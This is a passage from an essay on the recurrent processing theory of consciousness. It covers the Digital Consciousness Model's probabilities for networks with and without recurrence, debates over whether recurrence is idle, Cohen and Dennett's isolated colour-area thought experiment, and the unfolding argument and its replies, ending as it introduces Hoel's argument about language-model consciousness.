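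It can be hard to tell whether an existing network satisfies RPT-2. Butlin and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks trained to classify objects rely on local shapes and textures and tend to ignore how parts relate. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which Pang and others added feedback connections to a feedforward network, which made it sensitive to Kanizsa figures. But Lamme thinks these figures require only perceptual inference, not perceptual organisation, and if he is right, the result doesn't show that organisation needs recurrence. The Object Scene Representation Transformer is a more promising candidate for RPT-2, because it predicts how a scene would look from a new angle and so has to represent objects in space. Transformers are generally not recurrent, so a network like this may already come close to RPT-2 without RPT-1, provided that none of its parts repeats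 an operation.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

Butlin, Long and others again derived indicators from theories in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Shiller, Duffy and colleagues used a similar method to produce probabilities in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). Two of the 13 views of consciousness in their model are versions of RPT. The "pure" version attributes consciousness to recurrent processing of any content, while the "perceptual" version attributes it to feedback that refines and integrates what a system perceives.

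The researchers ran the model on humans, chickens, language models from 2024 and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They didn't include a vision network, but they published the weight that each version gives to each feature, so readers can calculate how one would do. In the pure version, recurrence has by far the most weight. Finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, and finding it absent multiplies them by about 0.1. The perceptual version also gives recurrence a lot of weight, but it adds integration, which means combining information into unified representations, and gives some weight to similarity to biological systems.

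The table starts from the model's standard prior probability of one in six. It assumes an artificial network that is complex, has layers and represents things, but isn't biologically similar to a brain. It treats each feature as definitely present or absent.

| Network | Pure version | Perceptual version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recurrence nor integration | 3% | 2% |
| Integration only | 3% | 14% |
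| Recurrence only | 92% | 57% |
| Both | 92% | 91% |

These percentages are calculated from the published weights, and Shiller and colleagues do not report them. They depend heavily on the prior, so comparisons between them are more informative than the values themselves. AlexNet belongs in the first row, and a feedforward network that built a complete organised percept would belong in the second. On the pure version, the second network's success at grouping would not change its percentage. On the perceptual version, that success would raise the percentage almost back to the prior, because integration would nearly offset the missing recurrence.

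The model's actual results are less extreme because it infers each feature from indicators that experts judge with some uncertainty. Even humans score only 0.6 on the pure version, their lowest result on any of the 13 views. The researchers think low scores like this mostly reflect a shortage of good indicators. ELIZA scores 0.03, its highest on any view.

For the 2024 language models, the evidence counted for consciousness on the pure version and against it on the perceptual version. The result for the pure version is fragile, because when the researchers started from a probability of one half, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness if they held that starting point loosely and lowered it if they held it firmly.

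The model's ambiguity about recurrence may be part of the difficulty. Its definition requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing, which would exclude S4 under either setting. But one of its indicators is whether a system applies "the same (or similar) functions" to its input several times, and an expert could reasonably answer yes for an ordinary deep network whose layers share no weights. The 13 consciousness experts who rated the views for plausibility from 0 to 10 gave both versions of RPT low scores, averaging 3.2 for the pure version and 3.9 for the perceptual version.

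The model also counts each feature separately towards the probability of consciousness, which Shiller and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for theories that require several features together. This is why a network with recurrence but no integration gets 57% on the perceptual version. If experience requires a percept organised by recurrence, as Lamme's 2020 paper seems to imply, that network should score close to zero, and so should a feedforward network with a perfectly organised percept.

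## Whether recurrence is idle if a feedforward network can do the same task

A theory that denies experience to a feedforward network with a perfectly organised percept has to explain what recurrence would have added. Critics suspect that it would have added nothing, and that recurrence is therefore idle. "Idle" can express at least three charges:

1. Recurrence is replaceable, because another mechanism could do the same job.
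2. Recurrence is useless, because it makes no difference even in a system that has it.
3. Experience is useless, because it adds nothing to what the recurrent activity already does.

If a feedforward network matches a recurrent one on some task, recurrence is replaceable for that task, but showing that it is useless requires a separate argument.

### Removing recurrence and replacing it

A part may do essential work even if something else can replace it. The heart does, for example, even though a machine can pump a patient's blood during surgery. Finding out whether a part does essential work requires removing it without replacing it.

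Suppose someone cuts the connections between neighbouring units in the loop, version (a) of the six-cell solver. A label can then never leave unit 1, so the loop outputs "no" for every pattern, including the full row. On a test in which half the rows are full and half have a gap, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. The damaged loop would fail even though versions (b) and (c) could still do the task.

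Removing recurrence harms trained networks too. Linsley and colleagues tested versions of their Pathfinder circuit that lacked part of the horizontal interaction between units, and all did worse than the complete circuit.

The evidence from living brains is less clean but supports the same conclusion. Magnetic pulses to early visual cortex interfere with seeing figures during two separate periods. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, a review of what recurrence does for vision, cite other experiments in which interventions impaired perception when they coincided with the arrival of returning signals. They consider it beyond doubt that the primate brain uses recurrence, and ask why it does. They discuss the possibility that a feedforward process is mainly responsible for recognition and recurrence only adjusts that process, for instance by directing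 attention, but recurrence would still be useful in that case.

So recurrence probably does make a difference in the brain. But these experiments measure what people can detect and report, so they support a role for recurrence in vision without showing that recurrence is experience.

### The effects of experience

Someone who accepts that recurrence is useful might still hold epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects.

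The identity reading of RPT avoids the charge of idleness. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) describes a general position called type identity, on which types of mental state are types of brain state, as water is H₂O. When water puts out a fire, H₂O puts it out, because they are the same thing. Similarly, suppose late activity in visual cortex leads someone to point at a textured square. If seeing the square is that activity, then seeing the square leads the person to point.

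Usher and colleagues find RPT hard to classify, because it seems to allow experience in non-biological systems with the right kind of network. The argument doesn't depend on the classification, as long as experience in the brain is identical to recurrent activity there. It fails if recurrent activity produces experience as something separate, because the activity might then cause the pointing by itself. Lamme's 2020 description of visual functions as "generating" a percept leaves room for that interpretation. The interpretation would be uncomfortable, because natural selection favours traits for their effects, so epiphenomenalism rules out an evolutionary account of consciousness.

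In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that Tononi's theory, their main target, separates consciousness from everything measurable and so leaves it with no causal power. They say other causal structure theories lead to the same "dissociative epiphenomenalism". RPT is a causal structure theory on the identity reading, so their argument would apply to it too.

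Applied to the identity reading, this claim conflates two of the charges. If a feedforward system would give the same reports without experience, then giving those reports doesn't require experience. But experience could still help produce them in people, just as a living heart pumps blood even though a mechanical pump can do so too.

### Whether the loop or the grouping explains the answer

A critic can grant that the recurrent activity has effects and ask which of its features are responsible for them. When someone inserts a coin into a vending machine and it releases a drink, the coin's weight and diameter explain why the machine accepted it. The date on the coin doesn't explain this, even though it is a real feature of the coin that caused the release, because a coin from another year would have had the same result.

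Being recurrent may be as irrelevant to the solver's answer as the date is. Versions (a) and (b) of the six-cell solver both answer yes because a label has reached cell 6. Stopping the label on its way changes the answer, but sending it up through layers rather than round a loop does not. If experience is the recurrence and not the grouping, then people point at the square because their visual systems have grouped the lines, and their experiencing it doesn't explain what they did. This objection is much harder to answer than epiphenomenalism, because it allows experience to be part of the cause and still leaves it irrelevant to the effect.

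One reply is that the brain has no feedforward network that could take over if recurrence were removed. A coin would still work a vending machine without its date, but a visual cortex without recurrent loops would apparently lose much of its ability to find figures. Recurrence is therefore a good explanation of why a particular person succeeded at the task rather than failed. But this doesn't show what success at the task depends on in general, and the comparison with a feedforward network is the right way to answer that question.

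Another reply is that the critic's idea of a function is too coarse. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, say that science must describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it". Usher and colleagues object that this treats functions as patterns of behaviour. Behaviourism defined mental states that way, which implied that any system that responded to stimuli as a person does would have the same mental states, including pain. Functionalism, which replaced behaviourism, defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so what happens between input and output also matters.

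This is a reasonable defence of looking inside a system, but it gives loops only limited support. A functionalist can use it to distinguish the loop from version (c), the single unit, because (c) skips all the intermediate results. But version (b) goes through the same intermediate results as the loop, in the same order, so to separate those two the functionalist needs a description fine enough to include which physical unit did each step. Usher and colleagues think such a description can still count as functional, since nobody has clearly defined where an algorithm ends and its implementation begins. That allows recurrence to be the function that matters for experience, but gives no reason to think it is.

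Human response times don't distinguish a loop from a feedforward network either. People take longer to trace longer curves, and in version (a) a label reaches cell 2 at step 1 and cell 6 at step 5. But if version (b) were built from real neurons, each layer would take time to respond, so the label would also reach cell 6 later than cell 2. The delay is evidence of step-by-step processing, which a feedforward network can do. The clearest advantages of the loop itself are that it reuses its units and can keep running.

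### Fewer units and longer paths

For a row of *n* cells, the recurrent network needs *n* units and *n* − 1 steps. Unfolding it into a feedforward network takes *n* − 1 layers of *n* units each.

| Cells in the row | Units in the loop | Steps | Units in the unfolded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 × 11 = 132 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 × 99 = 9,900 |

Doubling the row from six cells to twelve doubles the size of the loop but makes the unfolded network more than four times as large. Making the layers share one rule reduces what the network has to learn, but the hardware still needs a separate copy of every unit and connection for each layer, whereas a physical loop reuses the same ones.

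The table compares the loop only with its own unfolded version, which uses more units than this problem requires. A label needs to travel along the row in only one direction, so a one-way chain is enough. Unit 1 takes a label if cell 1 is filled, and each later unit takes one if its own cell is filled and the unit before it has a label. No unit's output returns to it, so the chain is feedforward, and it needs only six units for six cells and twelve for twelve. Version (c) needs only one unit in either case, although that unit needs more wires. The argument that loops need fewer resources therefore depends on the task.

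The case for recurrence is stronger for the 20-by-20 grid. Paths there can wind in any direction, so two paths may go through the same pair of neighbouring squares in opposite orders, and no single chain suits both. The shortest paths between opposite corners take 38 moves. A loop of 400 units can find these in 38 steps, and can find longer paths by running for more steps. An unfolded network would need 38 layers, or 15,200 units, to find the shortest paths, and another 400 units for each further move.

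This is why a network of fixed depth (a fixed number of successive operations between input and output) can handle only a bounded range of problems. If each unit receives signals only from its neighbours, the number of layers limits how far information can travel. If version (b) had twelve cells but still only five layers, unit 12 would never get a label, and the network would give the same answer to a full row as to a row with a gap at cell 9.

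Longer connections can extend a network's reach without adding layers. Version (c) handles twelve cells in one layer if it has twelve wires. But on the grid, a device like (c) needs a separate unit for each path, so it reduces depth only by making the network enormously wide. For any given size of grid, some feedforward network will work, but no single finite one will work for every size.

A physical loop has limits too. Six units can't take in a row of twelve cells, although the same rule applies to the longer row. People also look at pictures of limited size for a limited time, so in principle some feedforward network could match everything people will ever do on a grouping task. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte ask whether that network would be "realistic". For a neuroscientist, a realistic network has to fit inside the animal's brain and finish in a reasonable number of steps. Some recurrent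 networks would still be realistic after unfolding, but others would become far too large.

A recurrent network can also adjust its running time to the image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe one, built by Spoerer and colleagues, that keeps processing an image until its confidence in an answer reaches a set threshold. It stops early on easy images and runs longer on hard ones, and changing the threshold changes the balance between speed and accuracy. It was about as accurate as each of three feedforward networks of different sizes when the average amount of computation was equal. So it had no clear advantage over any one of them, but it could match all three. A feedforward network could gain part of this flexibility by giving its answer from an earlier layer on easy images, but it couldn't continue beyond its last layer.

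Recurrence can provide these savings only if repeating an operation is useful. For this reason, as Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, not every deep feedforward network can be compressed into an equivalent recurrent one. Some evidence suggests that repetition is often good enough. ResNets trained with certain layers forced to share weights, which makes them equivalent to recurrent networks, did about as well on standard vision tests as ordinary ResNets.

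Having fewer parameters might also make a recurrent network easier to train on limited data, as the Pathfinder results suggest. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte are cautious about this because very large feedforward networks often generalise surprisingly well.

### Whether economy is the right kind of function

Doerig and colleagues use the efficiency of recurrence as an argument against RPT. They accept that feedforward networks often need many more neurons than recurrent ones, though they mention image recognition as an exception. They argue that brains are recurrent because their processing has to fit inside a skull, not because recurrence is consciousness. Recurrence might still be a good marker of consciousness in people, but only because it accompanies complex information processing in general.

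The limited space in the skull explains why brains have recurrent connections, but not what experience is. If experience is recurrent activity, then people have experiences partly because their brains had to be compact, which is odd but not contradictory.

The point weakens the evidence for RPT more than the theory itself. In the masking experiments, recurrent activity disappears along with seeing. But if a compact brain needs recurrence for any difficult visual processing, we would expect the two to disappear together even if experience depended on the result of that processing and not on the recurrence itself. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell these explanations apart.

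A defender might respond that the function of experience is economy. Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, take the question of function to be what consciousness does for some aspect of psychological or neural processing, and think that false assumptions and a lack of clarity have held the subject back. One difficulty here is that economy is a benefit of recurrence, and it counts as a benefit of experience only if we already accept that recurrence and experience are the same.

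Whether an animal needs recurrence to save space also depends on how much space it has. Imagine two animals with identical visual cortex, one with a skull that barely holds its brain and the other with room for a complete unfolded network. Only the first needs loops, yet this difference seems irrelevant to what either animal sees. Saving resources is also too common to single out experience, since a loop in a computer program saves memory in much the same way, whatever the program is for.

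Flexibility is a better candidate. Lamme suggested in 2015 that conscious vision combines many mechanisms to solve problems too unusual for the visual system to have hardwired solutions. The loop on the grid can do something like this, because it can follow a path that nobody has drawn before. But the feedforward networks that solved Pathfinder also classified pictures that weren't in their training set. Their flexibility has a narrower range and requires more resources, so the difference is again one of economy and depth.

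On the identity reading, experience is recurrent processing, so it does whatever recurrence does in the brain. If recurrence does something useful there, as it almost certainly does, then so does experience, even if a process without experience could do the same thing. This answers the charge of idleness, but it assumes the identity and so gives doubters no reason to accept it.

### A colour area cut off from the rest of the brain

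*Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), by the psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes a thought experiment in which recurrence continues but loses most of its normal function. Surgeons isolate the parts of a patient's visual cortex that process colour. These areas still receive their normal input and respond normally, but they can no longer send signals to the areas responsible for attention, language and decisions. The rest of the brain is untouched. The patient looks at a red apple, recognises it as an apple, and says that it has no colour.

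The colour doesn't affect the patient in subtler ways either. If that shade of red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because even a change of mood would be an effect of the colour areas on the rest of the brain.

According to Cohen and Dennett, RPT implies that the patient experiences red but can't access the experience. They ask what could disprove the theory if this case doesn't, and why we should call the isolated activity conscious rather than unconscious. On the identity reading, the supposed experience would still have effects, but only on neurons inside the colour areas. It would make no difference to anything the patient says, does, remembers or feels.

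Cohen and Dennett also consider whether the isolated colour areas might have an experience of their own, as people often suppose of the right hemisphere in split-brain patients. Connecting the areas to a simple loudspeaker would produce no reports, because the areas can't select a thought or decide how to express it. Connecting them to a device with those abilities probably would produce reports of red. Cohen and Dennett think the device would make the colour conscious by giving a wider system access to it. A supporter of RPT could say that it merely revealed an experience that was already there, and the reports would be the same either way. The comparison with split-brain patients is also imperfect. The right hemisphere can guide a hand to draw what the patient denies seeing, but the isolated areas can't guide anything.

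Cohen and Dennett accept that experience can occur without behaviour. On their view, a completely paralysed person can be conscious, provided that functions such as attention and memory can still use what the person sees or hears.

A real experiment leads to a similar disagreement. People who glimpse a display of 9 to 12 letters can name only some of them. But if a cue afterwards picks out a subset, they can name all the letters in it, whichever subset it is. Lamme and Block infer that people experience all the letters but can access only a few. Cohen and Dennett argue that the brain stores most of the letters unconsciously until the cue directs attention to them. In a later version, the experimenters unexpectedly replaced some letters with letter-like shapes, and people still claimed to have seen only letters. This suggests that people overestimate how much they see, although they might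 have experienced the shapes without identifying them.

RPT may not imply that the patient sees red. Cohen and Dennett don't make clear whether the isolated areas can still send signals back to V1. If they can't, the surgery has cut some of the loops that matter to RPT, and a supporter could agree with the patient. On the organisation reading, a supporter could also say that colour cut off from the apple's shape isn't part of an organised percept. But a critic could avoid both problems by imagining that the surgeons isolate the whole visual cortex. Its loops and its organised percept would then survive, and the patient would claim to be blind.

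Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012) that a theory must explain what experience is like and not only what people can do with it. Lamme had already argued in 2006 that neural evidence should have the same standing as behaviour. By that standard, recurrence in the colour areas is evidence of colour experience, because it accompanies colour experience in clear cases. The patient's denial is weak evidence against colour experience, because the surgeons have disconnected the colour areas from speech, and the patient would deny seeing red whether or not those areas had an experience.

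In *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme*, Cohen and Dennett (2012) imagine a conversation in which Fahrenfort and Lamme tell the patient that he is conscious of the apple's redness, because they have detected recurrent processing in his colour areas. The patient insists that the apple looks grey and asks whether this suggests that local recurrence is not sufficient for awareness.

Sincere people can be wrong about their own experience, as Cohen and Dennett themselves argue in the case of the letters, so the conversation need not make the scientists look foolish, though it is meant to. Whether to believe the patient depends on how well supported the theory is and whether something else explains the denial, as the surgery does here.

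The surgery also means that nothing the patient says could support RPT's claim that he experiences red. The support has to come from people with intact brains, and in the clearest of those cases recurrence occurs together with the connections that the surgeons cut, so they can't show whether recurrence is enough by itself or only together with access. A critic could therefore say that RPT has just renamed what global workspace theorists call "preconscious" processing. RPT's best evidence would be cases with intact connections, such as the attentional blink, but those are disputed for the same reason.

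Cohen and Dennett are right that their imagined patient couldn't settle whether recurrence is sufficient for experience. But concluding that RPT lies outside science goes too far, because it also says that recurrence is necessary, and a person's clear report of seeing without recurrence would count against that claim. The same report from a feedforward machine would not persuade a supporter of the identity reading, who already believes that the machine experiences nothing.

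## The unfolding argument and the replies to it

A supporter of RPT can discount one report from a feedforward machine, but would find it harder to discount a machine that gives every report a person would give, in every experiment. Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a machine is mathematically possible, and that this makes RPT either false or unscientific. This is known as the unfolding argument.

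In 2018, Doerig and colleagues presented an earlier version that named recurrent processing in its title. The 2019 version covers all causal structure theories but concentrates on Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). IIT measures consciousness by a number, Φ (phi), which depends on how a system's parts affect one another and is zero in every feedforward network.

### Four premises and a dilemma

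The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the case of consciousness these rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
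4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness a priori, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

A person and their feedforward twin give all the same reports. If a proponent of a causal structure theory accepts that the twin is conscious, the theory is false, because it holds that recurrence is necessary for consciousness. If the proponent denies that the twin is conscious, no experiment can support the denial, and the only reason to believe it is a prior belief in the theory. Doerig and colleagues call this reasoning circular. They add that causal structure theories differ on which systems are conscious, and that nothing could settle those differences either.

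There are two ways to get the feedforward system in the second premise. One is to unroll a recurrent network through time, with one layer for each step, as in the five-layer version of the six-cell solver. The other relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a feedforward network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if that layer is wide enough. The theorem doesn't specify the width needed.

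Supporters of IIT had already accepted this mathematics. *Consciousness* (2014) describes feedforward equivalents for any computation that finishes within a fixed time, calls the consequence "rather startling", and concludes that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues conclude from the same fact that IIT can't be tested against evidence.

Doerig and colleagues apply the argument directly to the experiments on textured squares. A feedforward network could give exactly the same reports as the participants, including the misses under a mask, and still count as unconscious throughout under RPT. A recurrent network could give the reports of people who never see the figure, and RPT would imply that it is conscious. They infer that the experiments can't support RPT.

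Primate vision can involve recurrence even if a feedforward network can do perceptual grouping without it. But the network's success does weaken the case that experience is recurrence itself rather than something recurrence achieves.

The unfolding argument does not affect every reading of RPT. Doerig and colleagues exempt theories that tie consciousness to a function, and sketch a feedforward global workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next, so that other processes can consult them at any stage. The organisation reading is likewise exempt, because a feedforward twin that organised the scene would have what experience requires. A supporter who requires only algorithmic recurrence can accept an unrolled twin as recurrent, but not a twin built by approximation, whose layers need not repeat any computation. The argument still applies to the identity reading with physical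 loops and to the combined version that requires both organisation and recurrence.

### A feedforward implant

Doerig and colleagues illustrate the dilemma by imagining that surgeons replace the recurrent network that processes sound in someone's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming nerve impulses with the same outgoing impulses as the original network, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. The patient still says how pleasant the rain sounds and gives the same answers in every hearing test. If hearing depends on recurrence within the replaced network, the patient no longer hears anything.

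This reverses the case of Cohen and Dennett's patient, who denied seeing red. A supporter could attribute that denial to the severed connection with speech, and could explain this case in a similar way, because the implant sends the speech areas the impulses that normally accompany hearing. But if people could be so completely wrong about whether they hear, their reports would seem a less secure basis for any theory, including RPT. The supporter's best answer is that nobody in the actual experiments had an implant.

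The implant must also be large to cause trouble for RPT. Visual areas exchange signals with one another, so a feedforward device that received signals from V1 and sent others back to it would be part of a loop, even with no loop inside it. Doerig and colleagues say that the example works for the smallest part of the brain that is relevant under a given theory. For RPT, that part is a whole loop, so the surgeons would have to replace every area in it. Doerig and colleagues also point out that if the sound areas can't be isolated, one can unfold the entire brain, which avoids the difficulty.

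### Adding a loop and cancelling it

The argument also works in the other direction, because a feedforward network can gain a loop without any change in its answers. Split the network at one of its layers, so that it first computes f₁ and then f₂. At the split, insert a recurrent device that computes a reversible function g, followed by a feedforward stage that computes the inverse, g⁻¹. For any input x, the result is

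f₂(g⁻¹(g(f₁(x)))) = f₂(f₁(x)),

which is what the network computed before.

A ring of six on/off units illustrates this. At each step, every unit passes its state to the next unit. After nine steps, each state has gone round the ring one and a half times, so the pattern 111000 has become 000111. Six crossed wires then swap the two halves back, so the next stage receives the original pattern even though the pattern has been through a loop. Adding this ring to the single-unit version of the six-cell solver would not change any of its 64 answers.

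Doerig and colleagues use devices with far higher Φ than this ring. Since Φ can be made arbitrarily large, IIT would have to attribute a high level of consciousness to a network that behaves exactly like an unconscious one. They also use IIT's claim that a system's structure determines what its experience is like. Suppose a network reports seeing a cat, and an engineer inserts the structure that IIT associates with the smell of ham, then cancels its effect. According to IIT, the network smells ham while it reports seeing a cat.

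RPT is less vulnerable to these constructions. It has no formula for deriving an experience from a wiring diagram, and it can require recurrence among visual areas under suitable background conditions, which a ring of six units doesn't provide. The same requirement excludes the knee-jerk reflex, the example in the 2018 version, which runs through a recurrent loop with a single synapse and involves no conscious processing. An engineer could still meet the requirement by attaching a working copy of human visual cortex to a machine and ignoring the copy's output. That case would be much like Cohen and Dennett's isolated colour areas, and a supporter of the identity reading would again say that the experience was there.

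### Brain recordings and first-person experience as evidence

Several critics reject the first premise because it excludes first-person experience. They include Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, and the philosopher Niccolò Negro (2020). Tsuchiya and Negro later joined Usher and colleagues in a longer critique. One of its examples is an awake person looking attentively at a bright, unmasked picture. Other people don't need a report to conclude that this person sees the picture, because they know they would see it themselves.

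Herzog and colleagues respond that pure first-person experience can't be a foundation for science because researchers can measure it only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) make a related point about masking. Someone who misses a masked picture can't discover by introspection how the brain processed it, so introspection covers only one of the two conditions, seen and unseen, a theory has to explain.

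The implant shows another limit of first-person evidence. To check whether anything has changed, a patient has to use attention, memory and judgement, and the brain areas that support these receive the same impulses as before. So the patient will conclude that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true.

Appealing to first-person experience helps IIT more than RPT. IIT's supporters start from features they consider evident in every experience, such as unity, and derive physical requirements from them. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, says that theories can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. RPT grew out of recordings from monkeys and people and does not start from such features.

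Rejecting the fourth premise is more useful to RPT. Kleiner (2020), in *Brain states matter. A reply to the unfolding argument*, considers the ban on brain measurements unwarranted and shows that the argument fails without it. The premise also excludes brain activity only as an a priori indicator of consciousness. Someone could therefore accept it as written and still use Lamme's method, which relies on reports in clear cases and lets recordings overrule them only in unclear ones. To reach their conclusion, Doerig and colleagues need the stronger claim that recordings can never decide between systems that give the same reports. The best argument for that claim is that researchers learned to interpret recordings by studying human brains, and the feedforward twin differs from a human brain in the respect under dispute.

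Usher and colleagues also question the twin's reports. They suggest trusting a report when there is no reason to suspect deception, when the route from experience to speech is intact, and when the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, including brain structure. The twin doesn't meet the last condition, so RPT can deny that it has experience without contradicting good evidence. This doesn't show that the twin lacks experience, because the original question is whether wiring is a relevant resemblance.

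Usher and colleagues also describe an experiment to show that testing RPT need not be circular, because the result could be interpreted without assuming the theory. Researchers would disrupt recurrent processing with magnetic pulses, in themselves or in volunteers, and find out whether experience changed. Usher and colleagues anticipate the objection that the researchers should instead replace the recurrent circuits with feedforward ones that do the same job. They answer that the pulses still test RPT as an account of humans, and they advise against extending it to very different systems for now, a policy they call the "humility principle".

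Even in humans, though, pulses that disrupt recurrence also disrupt the functions it performs. Replacing the recurrent circuits with feedforward ones that perform the same functions would separate recurrence from those functions, but people's reports would then stay the same by design.

### Whether the twin is really equivalent

Other replies are that the twin doesn't exist or doesn't match the original closely enough. The psychologist Marius Usher argued in 2021 that the approximation theorems don't support the second premise. Feedforward networks approximate functions, whereas recurrent networks approximate dynamical systems, whose response depends on their current state as well as their input. Recurrent activity can also continue without any input, as it presumably does in dreams. According to the abstract of a talk making the same argument, posted on the seminar site World Wide, the equivalence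 may hold only for static functions and not for patterns over time.

This is a good objection to relying on approximation alone. It works less well against unrolling, because the starting state can be one of the inputs, and each layer can pass the current state to the next. The unrolled network can then reproduce activity that outlasts a picture, though only for a period fixed in advance. *Time consciousness* finds that the unfolding argument makes a related assumption, that experiments are a series of separate moments, with an input at one and an output at another. If experience is continuous, matching outputs at separate moments may leave something out. But the experiments behind RPT also collect answers at separate moments, so this objection gives RPT no new evidence.

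The twin may also respond differently to damage. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* argues that feedforward twins tend to diverge from the original when someone intervenes on them, and cannot repair themselves. In the six-cell solver, for example, destroying unit 3 of the loop makes it answer "no" to a full row, whereas destroying the copy of unit 3 in the last layer of the unfolded version leaves the answer unchanged. Doerig and colleagues count magnetic pulses and electrical stimulation as inputs, so an engineer could design a twin to respond correctly to any planned intervention, but allowing for every possible injury would be much harder. Still, a difference in how two systems break down is not by itself a reason to think that only one of them has experiences.

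Learning poses a larger problem for the second premise. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, 2025) proves that a feedforward network with fixed connections can't match a recurrent network whose connections change rapidly as it runs. Schurger also co-wrote the original argument. An article on Closer To Truth explains that the two networks can't stay equivalent indefinitely, because the recurrent network keeps modifying itself and its later behaviour depends on those changes.

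This result is a weaker defense of RPT than it may seem. A masking trial lasts about a second, and the result doesn't rule out a fixed network that matches a person for that long. The proof also compares a network that changes with one that doesn't, so it doesn't settle whether a feedforward network that kept learning could serve as the twin. Lamme has linked recurrence to learning, so the result offers RPT some support, but learning, rather than recurrence itself, would then block the substitution.

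Herzog and colleagues avoid these disputes by replacing the feedforward twin with a robot that runs a simulation of the person's brain on an ordinary serial computer. The simulation can include connections that change and activity that occurs without input. Usher and colleagues find this version less controversial but equally puzzling. They compare it with Block's thought experiment in which the population of China imitates a brain by telephone, with one person for each neuron. Block used the example against functionalism, because it seems doubtful that the population as a whole would taste ice cream. Usher and colleagues argue that if this example isn't conclusive, an argument of the same type for the opposite conclusion shouldn't be either.

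In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) illustrate the twins with two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit has three bits and eight internal states, one for each stage of the count. The two circuits go through corresponding states in the same order and differ only in the binary codes for those states. One set of codes requires feedback between the bits and gives Φ above zero, while the other lets signals between bits run in only one direction and gives Φ of zero.

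This rules out the objection that the feedforward twin needs more memory. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is either false or unfalsifiable, depending on the level at which researchers infer experience. If they infer it from the abstract pattern of inputs, outputs and states, the two tollbooths should be equally conscious and IIT is false. If they infer it from the particular binary codes, IIT can't be falsified, because its prediction comes from the same codes.

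The tollbooths are less informative about RPT. In the circuit with one-way signals, the first bit receives nothing from the other two. It still has to change as identical coins arrive, so its next value must depend on its last one. A unit whose output influences its own later activity is a small loop, so this circuit isn't a feedforward network in the sense that matters to RPT. The circuit is a counterexample to IIT in which both tollbooths have equal memory, but defenders of RPT can treat both as recurrent.

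### An argument that reaches too many theories

Kleiner also proved that the premises of the unfolding argument would cause the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) generalise the argument to any substitution that preserves reports, such as replacing a brain with a universal computer. A theory predicts a system's experience from its internal workings, while an experimenter infers that experience from its reports. If the prediction and the inference are independent, then for any system where they agree, another possible system gives the same reports but leads to a different prediction, and so contradicts the theory.

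A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on reports. But if the theory says that consciousness is just behaving as if one were conscious, no behaviour could show it to be wrong. Kleiner and Hoel therefore argue that a theory is open to substitution if its predictions are independent of what experimenters infer from reports and behaviour, and trivial if the two are too closely tied.

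Usher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering algorithms. Any program has alternatives that give the same answers, such as one that adds 5 to its input and then subtracts 5. A more substantial example is Block's Blockhead, a machine that answers questions by searching a huge table of stored replies and could behave just like a person who thinks about them. So for any theory that ties consciousness to a particular kind of information processing, there could be systems that behave identically but process information differently. Usher and colleagues infer that the unfolding argument's reasoning must be faulty, because it would rule out these theories too, and with them much of cognitive science.

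Herzog and colleagues answered this point on behalf of global workspace theory. They say that no theorem shows that the same inputs and outputs can occur both with and without a global workspace, and that a lookup table has a workspace too if one defines the workspace by its function. But a lookup table doesn't broadcast anything from one part to another. Saying it has a workspace makes "function" mean little more than outward behaviour, which brings back the triviality problem. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) also defended functionalist theories against Kleiner and Hoel. Hoel has since replied that a theory whose predictions always change with the reports is trivial.

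This is a limited gain for RPT. Critics can't use the unfolding argument to favor global workspace theory over RPT unless they can explain why substitutes for the workspace don't matter, but substitutes for recurrent processing may still count against RPT. Someone who accepts the general argument will reject RPT along with most of its rivals.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, propose a different requirement, that whatever a theory introduces to explain consciousness must help explain how the system produces its behaviour. Researchers can apply this requirement before any experiment. On a plain interpretation, recurrence in the brain meets it, because disrupting recurrence makes people worse at finding figures. It is harder to show that Φ meets it, because a recurrent device whose effect the next stage cancels can raise Φ without changing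 behaviour. Because the requirement concerns the mechanism in the system at hand, it favours RPT more than a comparison with every possible twin does.

### Language models and lookup tables

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) applies the substitution argument to AI by comparing three systems with the same outputs: a language model whose connections no longer change, a feedforward network with one very wide layer between input and output, and a lookup table that lists an answer for every possible input.

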